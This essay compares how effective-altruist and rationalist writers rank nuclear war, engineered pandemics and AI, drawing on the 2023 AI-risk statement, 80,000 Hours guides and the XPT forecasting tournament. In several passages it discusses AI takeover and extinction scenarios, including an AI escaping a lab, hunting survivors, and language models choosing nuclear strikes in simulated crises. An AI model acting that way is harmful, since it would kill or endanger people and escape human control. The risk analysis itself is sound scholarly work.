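# Nuclear, biological and AI catastrophe compared: how effective-altruist and rationalist writers rank the risks

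## What is being compared, and who is comparing it

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It overlaps with the rationalist community, which grew up around online essays about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Writers in both groups have for years ranked nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI against one another. They usually put AI first because they think it is the most likely of the three to kill everyone or ruin humanity's long-run prospects. Critics object that this standard gives too little weight to disasters that would kill millions or billions of people but not everyone.

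The comparison reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. The *Statement on AI Risk* asks the whole world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks", and names pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it had more than 350 signatories. Some of them came from fields that deal with the other risks, including Angela Kane, who once ran the United Nations' disarmament office, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who models the effects of nuclear war.

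The sentence groups an outcome, extinction, with pandemics and nuclear wars, which are events that stop short of extinction in nearly all the versions anyone has studied. "Alongside" could therefore concern how likely the dangers are, how bad they would be, or only how much effort governments owe them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a bolder headline, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Yet the comparisons that Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, drew in that release were about preparation, and they don't depend on pandemics or nuclear weapons being able to kill everyone. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that the world had managed to cooperate against nuclear war.

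At least one signatory read the sentence in a way its organisers are very unlikely to have wanted. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, posted two days later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that he does not think AI threatens human extinction at all. He had put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", as dangers to take seriously without panic, and had reasoned that the world could surely put as much effort into AI as into future pandemics. He concluded that he should have looked harder at the word "extinction". This one case may be unusual, but Schneier assesses risks for a living, and the wording still allowed him to sign a claim he rejects.

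### The terms, and four cases

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. It also wouldn't be a disaster if humans slowly evolved into another species that was just as intelligent and sentient.

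Existential risk includes more than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition covers anything that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and the EA Forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* uses it as a starting point. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilt or a dictatorship that never ended. Greaves prefers to speak of the permanent loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of its value across all possible outcomes.

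The choice between judging by results and judging by expectation matters a good deal for nuclear war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war leaves a 5% chance that industrial civilisation never returns, and that this outcome would destroy nine-tenths of the future's value. Judged by expectation, the war reduces the future's value by 4.5%, which is an immense loss but not a large fraction. Judged by results, the same war would be an existential catastrophe in one case out of twenty, and nobody living through its aftermath could tell which case they were in. Greaves raises the same difficulty about a totalitarian takeover, since people who see it happen can think it is permanent but cannot know.

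A global catastrophe is a disaster above some threshold of deaths or damage, but writers disagree about the threshold. The EA Forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* uses the loose one that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave in 2008, which excludes a disaster with 10,000 deaths, includes one with 10 million, and is vague in between. Forecasters often ask about the death of 10% of the world's population, which is now roughly 800 million people, or 80 times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković considered enough. A sub-extinction disaster is one that kills very many people but leaves survivors, whatever happens to them afterwards.

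Four cases show how the terms come apart.

| Case | Kills everyone? | Existential? | Over 10 million deaths? | Over 10% of people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional nuclear exchange against cities | No | Only if a wider collapse follows and lasts | Very probably | Disputed: depends on famine |
| Full war between the US and Russia | Very unlikely | Only if survivors never rebuild | Yes | Probably, if famine follows |
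| Pandemic that kills 10% of people | No | Only if recovery fails | Yes | At the line, by construction |
| Permanent AI-backed dictatorship that kills few | No | Yes | No | No |

The top three rows are sub-extinction disasters, which become existential only through something that happens later, such as a failure to recover. The dictatorship is existential from the start, assuming it really is permanent, and passes neither threshold of deaths. *Venn diagrams* also allows for what Ord calls a desired dystopia, in which most people at the time approve of the arrangement that ruins their prospects, and nobody living in it may recognise a catastrophe. Whether it counts as one depends on the values of whoever is judging. A ranking by existential risk can therefore put an event that kills almost no one above one that kills 800 million people, which is a large part of what the critics object to.

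Longtermism makes such an ordering seem natural. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time. If humanity lasts, most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born, so an event that prevents their lives or makes them wretched is worse than any disaster from which the world recovers. Derek Parfit and Bostrom supplied the arguments that most of these writers rely on. Greaves, who is sympathetic, observes that on this view even a tiny cut in the probability of existential catastrophe can be very valuable, though she adds that philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be so bad. A person who expects AI to kill the eight billion people now alive can rank it first without any argument about future generations, and the 2023 statement does not mention them.

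Definitions can also settle part of the ranking before anyone examines a hazard. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a commentary on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo (2024) argues that human extinction would usually not be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species would probably evolve. He supposes that a repeat of the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago kills every human. He doubles 66 million to allow for further impacts and takes 132 million years as the average wait for a successor species. With a billion habitable years left on Earth, the chance that no successor appears is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. A hostile AI would be different, since it would stay in control and leave no room for successors.

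By Grilo's estimate, then, extinction by almost any means other than AI barely belongs on the list of risks. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on a single observed interval and assumes that intelligence appears at a steady rate. Neither seems a safe guide to how often evolution produces anything like a human. The example lends some support to another EA Forum post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, which argues that working assumptions have become part of the vocabulary and now lead writers away from estimating expected value directly.

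The three hazards also overlap. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how a race between the United States and China to build far more capable AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. Militaries might let software make launch decisions to save time in a crisis. A government might strike early because it feared, rightly or wrongly, that its rival's AI would soon find its submarines and missile launchers. The paper also cites warnings that AI could help states or smaller groups invent biological weapons. An author ranking the risks has to decide whether to count a nuclear war caused by an AI race as a nuclear or an AI catastrophe. Longtermist writers describe part of this overlap with the term "existential risk factor", which means something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one, as a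 war between great powers might.

### The outlets

Much of the writing that compares these risks appears in a few outlets whose staff, contributors and donors overlap. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and ranks the world's problems to inform it, publishes the fullest account of its funding. According to *Our donors*, it had received about £45 million by January 2026. More than £20 million of that, at least 44%, came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and older articles use that name. The donor list also includes the investor Jaan Tallinn and, for years before 2017, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency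 entrepreneur later convicted of fraud.

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors in the AI company Anthropic, according to the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. It is hard to say how such an investment would bias someone, since an investor might want the public calm about AI, or alarmed and well disposed towards a company that advertises its caution. A simpler worry is selection, which doesn't require any donor to pressure an editor. People who already think AI is the greatest danger give money to outlets that agree with them, those outlets grow, and their view looks more widely shared than it would if the money had gone elsewhere.

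The EA Forum and LessWrong are discussion sites where anyone can post and readers vote on what they see, so an article there has only its author's authority. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, runs the EA Forum. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists the charity's chief executive as a member of a trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over Anthropic. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, runs LessWrong, the rationalist community's main site. Astral Codex Ten is a newsletter written by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who sells subscriptions to it. Asterisk is a quarterly magazine with editors and commissioned pieces, and it has many of the same contributors.

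Future Perfect is the exception in its readership because it is a section of Vox, a general news site. It began in October 2018 with a $380,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation (Nieman Lab, 2018). It has clear roots in the movement. In *Future Perfect*, a talk about the section's first year, Piper recalled that she first heard rumours of the project at an effective altruism conference, and the talk's published summary gives the section's aim as covering critical issues "through the lens of effective altruism".

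Future Perfect has drawn its money from more varied sources than 80,000 Hours has. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry lists its major donors up to 2023 as Rockefeller, James McClave, Animal Charity Evaluators and the BEMC Foundation. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, adds a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation in August 2022. Vox's 2024 staff page, *Kelsey Piper*, states that the company keeps editorial decisions separate from fundraising, and mentions that Piper also wrote for Asterisk. Under Vox's ethics guidelines (2026), writers disclose a current grant or investment when they cover the company it came from. This rule is less helpful for articles about a cause that a funder cares about, where a reader comparing AI with pandemics would most want to know about the funding.

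### Three complaints in one

Critics who say these writers neglect the victims of lesser disasters are usually making three claims at once, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One complaint is that writers who rank a war that kills half of humanity far below an event that kills all of it give too little moral weight to the dead and to the people left hungry, injured and bereaved. This is a dispute about values, so no record of deaths or spending can settle it. The writers can reply that they count every one of those people in full and then count future people as well. Critics can answer that once future people are counted, the living barely affect the ranking.

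Another question is where the next dollar should go. The answer depends on moral weight, on what a dollar can achieve, and on neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem already receives. Someone who cares only about people now alive might still fund AI safety because few others do, and a funder concerned only with extinction might pay for disease surveillance. A lopsided grant budget is therefore weak evidence that the grantmaker gives survivors little moral weight, though it may be good evidence of a mistake about costs.

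The third complaint, that talk of extinction draws readers away from other dangers, was the one heard most in 2023. Schneier endorsed a version of it by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who wanted more weight on urgent risks from AI because existing systems already do concentrated harm. TechTarget reported a similar view, that society should deal with bias in AI systems instead. Both views contrast extinction with present harms from AI, so a critic who extends the argument to pandemics or nuclear war has to show that talk of extinction draws attention away from those dangers too. It might not, since the 2023 statement mentioned both. Hendrycks replied at the time that governments and companies should address the immediate risks and the later ones together. Researchers can test directly with readers whether those who hear about extinction still care about the other dangers.

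## How published articles frame the comparison

Writers who compare nuclear war, pandemics and AI have to choose what to measure, such as the chance that everyone dies, the expected number of deaths, how sure people are that the danger is real, or how little attention it gets. The choice often determines the ranking. Each article discussed here uses one of these measures fairly openly, but the articles are a selection and can't show how common any framing is. Some articles mention both AI and nuclear weapons without ranking them. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from September 2026, Kluth only borrows Cold War images, such as two drivers racing at each other, to describe the contest between AI companies.

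*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives rough counts of academic papers by hazard. Jehn and colleagues searched a large open catalogue of publications for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" and got 3,437 results. They grouped documents that cite the same references and kept the ten relevant groups. AI, climate change and pandemics each have a group. AI has the most papers, with climate change a close second. Nuclear war has no group of its own, which surprised Jehn and colleagues because scholars have studied it for about as long as they have studied climate change.

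This doesn't show that academics neglect nuclear war. The search finds only texts that use one of the two phrases, and a specialist in deterrence or arms control could spend a whole career on nuclear war without using either. The meaning of the phrases also varies between groups of papers, so a count of papers on "existential risk" combines rather different things. Most of the AI papers concentrate on extinction without separating it from lesser catastrophes. Only two of the climate papers discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be, and one extends the term to threats against the survival and basic needs of a single community.

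### Ranking by existential risk

80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* is a long guide for people choosing a career, with most of its figures from 2024 or earlier. It puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 0.01% and rates the problem as less pressing than the organisation's top priorities. The estimate is this low even though 80,000 Hours thinks the chance of some nuclear war in that period is 20–50%, and its best guess is close to a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100.

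In the section headed "What about catastrophes that aren't existential?", 80,000 Hours uses the 1 in 10 estimate to put a reader's chance of dying in a nuclear war at something like 1%, similar to the chance of being murdered. It concludes that nuclear war would still be one of the world's most pressing problems if the existential risk were set aside. In a later list of objections, it calls the effects on present society "a comparable reason" to work on the problem, alongside the existential risk, and says that readers who disagree should probably work on a more plausible existential risk.

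The 80,000 Hours guide considers the people who die in a war that others survive, but it lacks a common scale for comparing those deaths with extinction. Among people alive today, a 1 in 10 chance of losing at least a tenth of eight billion people means at least 80 million expected deaths. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all eight billion means 800,000. Wars that leave survivors therefore account for at least about a hundred times as many expected deaths. To find the two risks comparable, someone has to treat extinction as roughly a hundred times worse than the deaths of eight billion people. That gives the future a lot of weight, but far less than a strict longtermist would give it.

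The same calculation shows when AI would rank first even if only people alive today count. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone this century also comes to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can rank AI above nuclear war on that basis, but someone who puts it at 0.1% would also have to count future people. Two people who seem to disagree about the moral weight of survivors may instead disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

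The 0.01% estimate also depends on a guess about recovery. 80,000 Hours considers whether a nuclear war might ruin the future indirectly, for instance by leaving society more exposed to a later pandemic. It guesses that these indirect effects are no more likely to lead to existential catastrophe than the direct ones, but acknowledges that there is very little clear evidence. If the indirect effects make up half the estimate and are a hundred times more likely to lead to existential catastrophe than 80,000 Hours thinks, the existential risk from nuclear war would be about 0.5%.

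Some effective altruists rank engineered pandemics above nuclear war because a designed disease might kill everyone, while a war almost certainly wouldn't. Others reply that this conflates extinction risk with existential risk, and they also doubt that many diseases could kill over 99.9% of people. A few focus on neglectedness instead. They accept that AI should get more money in total, but think so little goes to feeding people through a nuclear winter that an extra dollar there might do as much good as one spent on AI. 80,000 Hours also considers neglectedness, and guesses that nuclear risk is probably less neglected than AI risk.

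### A known danger against a speculative one

Other writers put nuclear war and pandemics first because they are more certain that those dangers are real. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes that to him the two are "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". He then describes a project in which his team tried to work out how an AI could kill every human using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. The team considered only complete extinction, not societal collapse.

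Vermeer's article ranks the risks in two ways that don't match. It puts nuclear war ahead of AI for tangibility, but nuclear war does badly on the team's test of whether a threat could cause human extinction. The team expected some people to survive even if an AI controlled all of the roughly 12,000 warheads. Nuclear war is tangible in a form that leaves survivors, and nobody has experienced one that kills everyone. Vermeer is in effect comparing the familiar version of nuclear war with the most extreme version of an AI disaster. It would be fairer to compare a war that kills millions with an AI disaster that kills millions, or to compare extinction with extinction.

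The project's design limits it in two more ways. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, so the result isn't a probability. The team also started from three known threats. Those who fear AI most tend to worry that a system much cleverer than its makers would find a method nobody had listed, and this approach couldn't identify one. Vermeer's advice is less controversial than his ranking. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

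In *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article from September 2026, Broad and Metz quote Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, comparing an AI that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions with a virus that does the same. He calls it "no contest" and says he would worry about the virus. Because the death tolls are equal, the comparison depends only on likelihood, and viruses have a long record of killing people. But his comparison stops at millions, and people who rank AI first mostly do so because they think it could kill everyone. He also treats the two risks as separate, although Broad and Metz had just mentioned that AI might help someone make a virus. And he is talking about the near term ("We are very far away"), whereas a ranking for the century has to include systems that nobody has built yet.

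In the same article, James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, offers a psychological explanation. He says people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, which is why flying frightens them more than driving. Crash records show that driving is more dangerous, but AI has no comparable record, so Hammitt can explain how fear of AI might be mistaken but can't show that it is. His point could just as well suggest that people have grown too comfortable with nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945.

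Being familiar with a danger can also affect which numbers seem small. Broad and Metz write that scientists regard the threat of a pandemic wiping out most human life as "low, if not zero", citing Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from a pandemic within a century. That estimate is not close to zero, and it is more than 300 times the figure that 80,000 Hours gives for nuclear war.

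In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who founded the company AMI Labs, says that any guess at the probability of AI doom is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone can consistently rank two probabilities without being able to put a number on either, but both of these terms are ambiguous. Axios notes that some people use "doom" for extinction and others for a collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and "nuclear holocaust" could mean any very large war. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity, and accepts 80,000 Hours' estimate of a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, would agree with LeCun. But if they also accept 80,000 Hours' figure for the existential risk from nuclear war, they would put the existential risk from AI a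 hundred times higher.

A better argument for prioritizing known dangers is that estimates of AI extinction risk are unreliable. The 2026 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these percentages don't come from any validated model or method, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on them. It treats this problem as specific to AI extinction and doesn't object to forecasting in general.

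*We're all going to die?* (2026), a newsletter post by a political scientist, instead separates risk, where past cases let you work out the odds, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases, and puts all existential threats under uncertainty. By this reasoning, a nuclear war that ends humanity is as speculative as an AI that does. That seems closer to the truth. We can learn something from false alarms and weapons tests about how a war might begin and what the first explosions would do, but almost nothing about whether the last survivors would rebuild. The appeal to known dangers is a good reason to prepare for wars and pandemics that kill millions, but it doesn't help much in ranking causes of extinction.

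World Journal's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Chinese-language summary of a Guardian article from September 2026, quotes Des Browne, a former British defence secretary with long experience of nuclear policy. He believes that a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human abilities, would pose a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons or perhaps a greater one.

### Dangers that feed one another

Some writers doubt that the hazards can be compared. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, criticises the 2023 statement for setting AI beside nuclear war. It argues that the sudden effects of a nuclear attack are a poor model for AI, and that treating the two as equals invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Other writers look at how one danger changes the chance of another.

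Keating (2025), in the Vox article *When it comes to nukes and AI*, calls an AI that kills everyone a far-fetched fear, "for now at least", and worries more about leaders who consult AI in a crisis. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. Once officers have confirmed the attack and briefed the president, the president may have only two or three minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Commanders are interested in AI because it can analyze warning data quickly, which might give leaders more time to decide. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could honor that commitment and still order a launch because of a mistaken AI analysis. The strategist Peter Singer tells Keating that AI won't kill anyone with a nuclear weapon soon, but that it may make humans more likely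 to.

Keating compares two routes to nuclear use: a machine that launches the weapons itself and a machine that misleads the people who launch them. He makes a good case that the second is more realistic. His argument doesn't extend to AI dangers that don't involve nuclear weapons, such as help with making a pathogen, and he doesn't estimate how much more likely war becomes. On a Lawfare podcast, he said more broadly that people discussing AI and nuclear weapons should worry more about the weapons. He thinks the political and technical tools of the past eighty years can still prevent a nuclear war.

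*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, argues that researchers and policymakers have focused on an AI launching weapons and neglected more likely dangers. It opens with a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises. The study let the models make the decision, which governments say they will not allow, so it is less informative about how a president with an AI adviser would act.

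In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett argues that AI adds a new category of risk and also changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of the old ones. She began her career in nuclear non-proliferation and writes that she has always thought of nuclear weapons first when she hears the phrase "existential risks". The article follows an 18-month joint project between her organisation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI, nuclear and other large risks. The project included meetings with specialists on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military dangers. Kellett doesn't estimate how large the changes are, and without some idea of their size nobody can tell whether the interaction between AI and another danger deserves more money than either danger alone.

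It can matter a lot whether a nuclear war that AI helps to cause is counted as a nuclear or an AI catastrophe. Suppose that putting AI into military systems raises the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity from 10% to 12%. The extra two percentage points come to 16 million expected deaths, and an author who adds them to the totals for both dangers has counted the same people twice. A government could reduce those deaths with rules about AI in early-warning systems or by taking missiles off alert, and it would want to compare the costs of the two, which it can do without deciding how to classify the war.

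Critics of effective altruism aren't the only people who take this view. In an interview Rodriguez recorded for 80,000 Hours in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that AI could encourage arms races and riskier military postures and shorten the time for decisions, even if it never undermined nuclear deterrence. But AI could also improve early warning, which 80,000 Hours points out would give leaders more time and information and so make mistakes less likely. A plausible account of how AI could cause a war is therefore not enough to show that it makes war more likely overall.

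### A personal stake in place of the far future

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, argues in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that people often don't need to care about the far future to worry about existential risk. He complains that effective altruists introduce AI risk by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000, when they could use the much simpler message that "if you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He relies on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He makes the same argument about pandemics and nuclear war, because the projects that longtermists fund against them mostly focus on the next 10 to 30 years.

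This comparison uses the chance that the reader, or people the reader knows, will die from each risk. That should move nuclear war up the ranking, because a death counts the same whether or not others survive. The distinction between extinction and a lesser disaster therefore matters much less. 80,000 Hours puts the reader's chance of dying in a nuclear war at about 1%, so AI ranks first only if its chance of killing the reader is above 1%. Oddly, this measure also gives someone in New Zealand less reason to care about nuclear war than someone in New York, and an 80-year-old little reason to care about anything expected after 2040.

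To illustrate where longtermists and other people would disagree, Alexander imagines a choice between preventing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills all 10 billion people and rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain. He assumes that poverty is a tenth as bad as death, so each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who cares only about the present is indifferent, while a longtermist prefers to prevent the war. Alexander admits that he had to make the rescue certain for the math to work. The war is just as artificial, since hardly anyone who studies the subject expects a nuclear war to kill everyone. If it killed a tenth of the population instead, preventing it would be worth 10 million lives, and the person who cares only about the present would choose to end the poverty. The right choice for the longtermist would depend on whether the survivors recovered.

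Alexander claims that, in practice, longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree about what to do. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, reached a similar conclusion in papers from 2015 and 2019. According to Jehn and colleagues, Baum argued that most measures against global catastrophe are justified on near-term grounds alone, and only some depend on concern for the long-term future.

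The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill replied below Alexander's essay that the agreement is fragile. Someone who cares only about the present might learn how powerful AI could become and decide to speed up its development, because a well-behaved AI could bring enormous benefits within their lifetime. They would accept a risk of extinction that a longtermist wouldn't. MacAskill also thought that a campaign about existential risk would in practice be about AI, since he and most people in the field believed that AI poses most of the risk. If he is right, Alexander's framing changes the reason for the ranking but leaves AI at the top. MacAskill did agree that the world should do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

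Alexander expected his framing to move the argument from moral philosophy to whether there is a high chance that everyone will die soon. He has since argued that question at length. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he begins by disputing Pinker's reasons for doubting superintelligence. He argues that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the last, so a model will eventually exceed human intelligence.

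### Does extinction make any cost tolerable?

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (Homeland Security News Wire, September 2026) criticizes reasoning that puts extinction on one side of a calculation, because "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable".

If only living people count, the claim is arithmetically false. Alexander values a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which the most effective charities could save for about $30 million, or roughly $4,300 a life. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician who until recently worried more about climate change, calculates that a 0.1% cut would save over eight million expected lives. At Alexander's price per life, that cut is worth about $34 billion, so a plan that achieved it for $100 billion would save fewer expected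 lives per dollar than the charities.

However, the spending ceiling depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. Rich governments often use several million dollars per life when they write safety regulations. At $4.3 million, a thousand times Alexander's price, Gowers's 0.1% would justify spending $34 trillion, and hardly any policy costs that much. At that value, the complaint is nearly right in practice, even for someone who gives future generations no weight.

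Counting future people makes the argument stronger still. Suppose, for example, that 100 trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would then save 100 million lives in expectation. That is more than the 80 million expected deaths from nuclear war in the earlier calculation, so this reasoning would justify a policy certain to kill 80 million people if it achieved that reduction. Few longtermists would accept such a policy. They can say that some acts are wrong whatever the total, or that a disaster on that scale would itself endanger the future. Alexander gives a humbler reason, that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities.

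Writers who take the risk of extinction seriously don't always accept the sacrifices involved in preventing it. Vermeer concludes that it isn't absurd to think AI could kill everyone, but he opposes shutting down AI development because people want its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

Homeland Security News Wire recommends the example of the physicists who in 1942 asked whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The example is good, but it doesn't clearly favour the sceptics. The physicists looked for evidence that the test was safe before it took place, whereas the article's standard requires extraordinary evidence from people who say that AI is dangerous. They also knew enough physics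 to do the calculation. Nobody can do the equivalent for AI, so the conclusion depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

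## What forecasters and experts estimate

The best-known estimates in this debate come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. For all causes together he gave 1 in 6. By these estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The estimates are one author's judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases.

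Some other authors give far lower estimates than Ord. Hadshar, who has written up several sets of forecasts about AI, lists estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI that range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a 20,000-fold difference. For pandemics, Williams lists estimates from 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%. Definitions and end dates differ, but that can hardly account for a factor of 20,000.

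Joseph Carlsmith is unusual in breaking his estimate into steps, which Hadshar sets out. He gives a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan and act strategically. If they can, he thinks it 80% likely that there will be strong incentives to use them. He then gives a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive. Finally, he gives a 65% chance that some of the systems in use will then do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplied together, these come to about 14%, and he puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 5%. Breaking the estimate into steps lets a critic say which one is wrong. But each step is still a guess, and changing the 40% to 10% lowers the 14% to about 3%.

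### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It had the 169 participants debate one another to try to improve on the forecasts people make alone. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions. The other 80 were experts, whom the institute recruited through advertisements and by contacting university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

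Clancy (2024) describes the forecasting rounds in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and all could revise them. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. In the last round, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. There were 59 questions, and people typically spent dozens of hours on them.

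Because a correct prediction of extinction can't be rewarded, the institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for good written arguments. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would predict, and scored better the closer they came.

In the XPT, a catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died within it. Extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe. He estimates that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. The two categories don't cover all existential risks, since a permanent dictatorship could arise without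 meeting either threshold.

The institute handled pathogens differently because its funders worried that written arguments about them could help someone cause a pandemic. Participants estimated the worst outcomes only in surveys before and after the tournament, and did not debate them.

These are the median estimates for the period to 2100, as Hadshar, Williams and 80,000 Hours report them. The last column gives estimates from experts in each hazard.

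| Cause | Catastrophe (over 10% die): superforecasters | Extinction (under 5,000 left): superforecasters | Extinction: experts in that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.01%, including natural pathogens |

The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

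### The threshold decides the order

Superforecasters in the XPT thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. Because the ranking depends on the number of deaths, a writer can correctly cite the XPT to say either that forecasters think AI is the greater danger or that they fear nuclear war more.

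The reversal happens because superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear or biological one to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast gives a crude estimate that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 and one engineered pandemic in 80. Alexander's explanation is that an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, while bombs and diseases would not reach everyone.

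Many participants doubted that even an AI would go to the trouble of killing everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 in tribes without outside contact, and others asked why a machine would spend resources on killing people who could not threaten it. The other side answered that an AI might kill everyone as a side effect, for instance by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or might use technology nobody has thought of. The two sides disagreed about what an advanced AI would want and be able to do, and knowing more about past wars or epidemics wouldn't settle that.

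The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear war also depends on the date. They thought nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%), but AI three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is much higher, at a hundred to one, although Hadshar writes that he and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks and rounds their 2050 and 2100 ratios to "roughly an order of magnitude". They also disagree about pandemics. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is over 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction.

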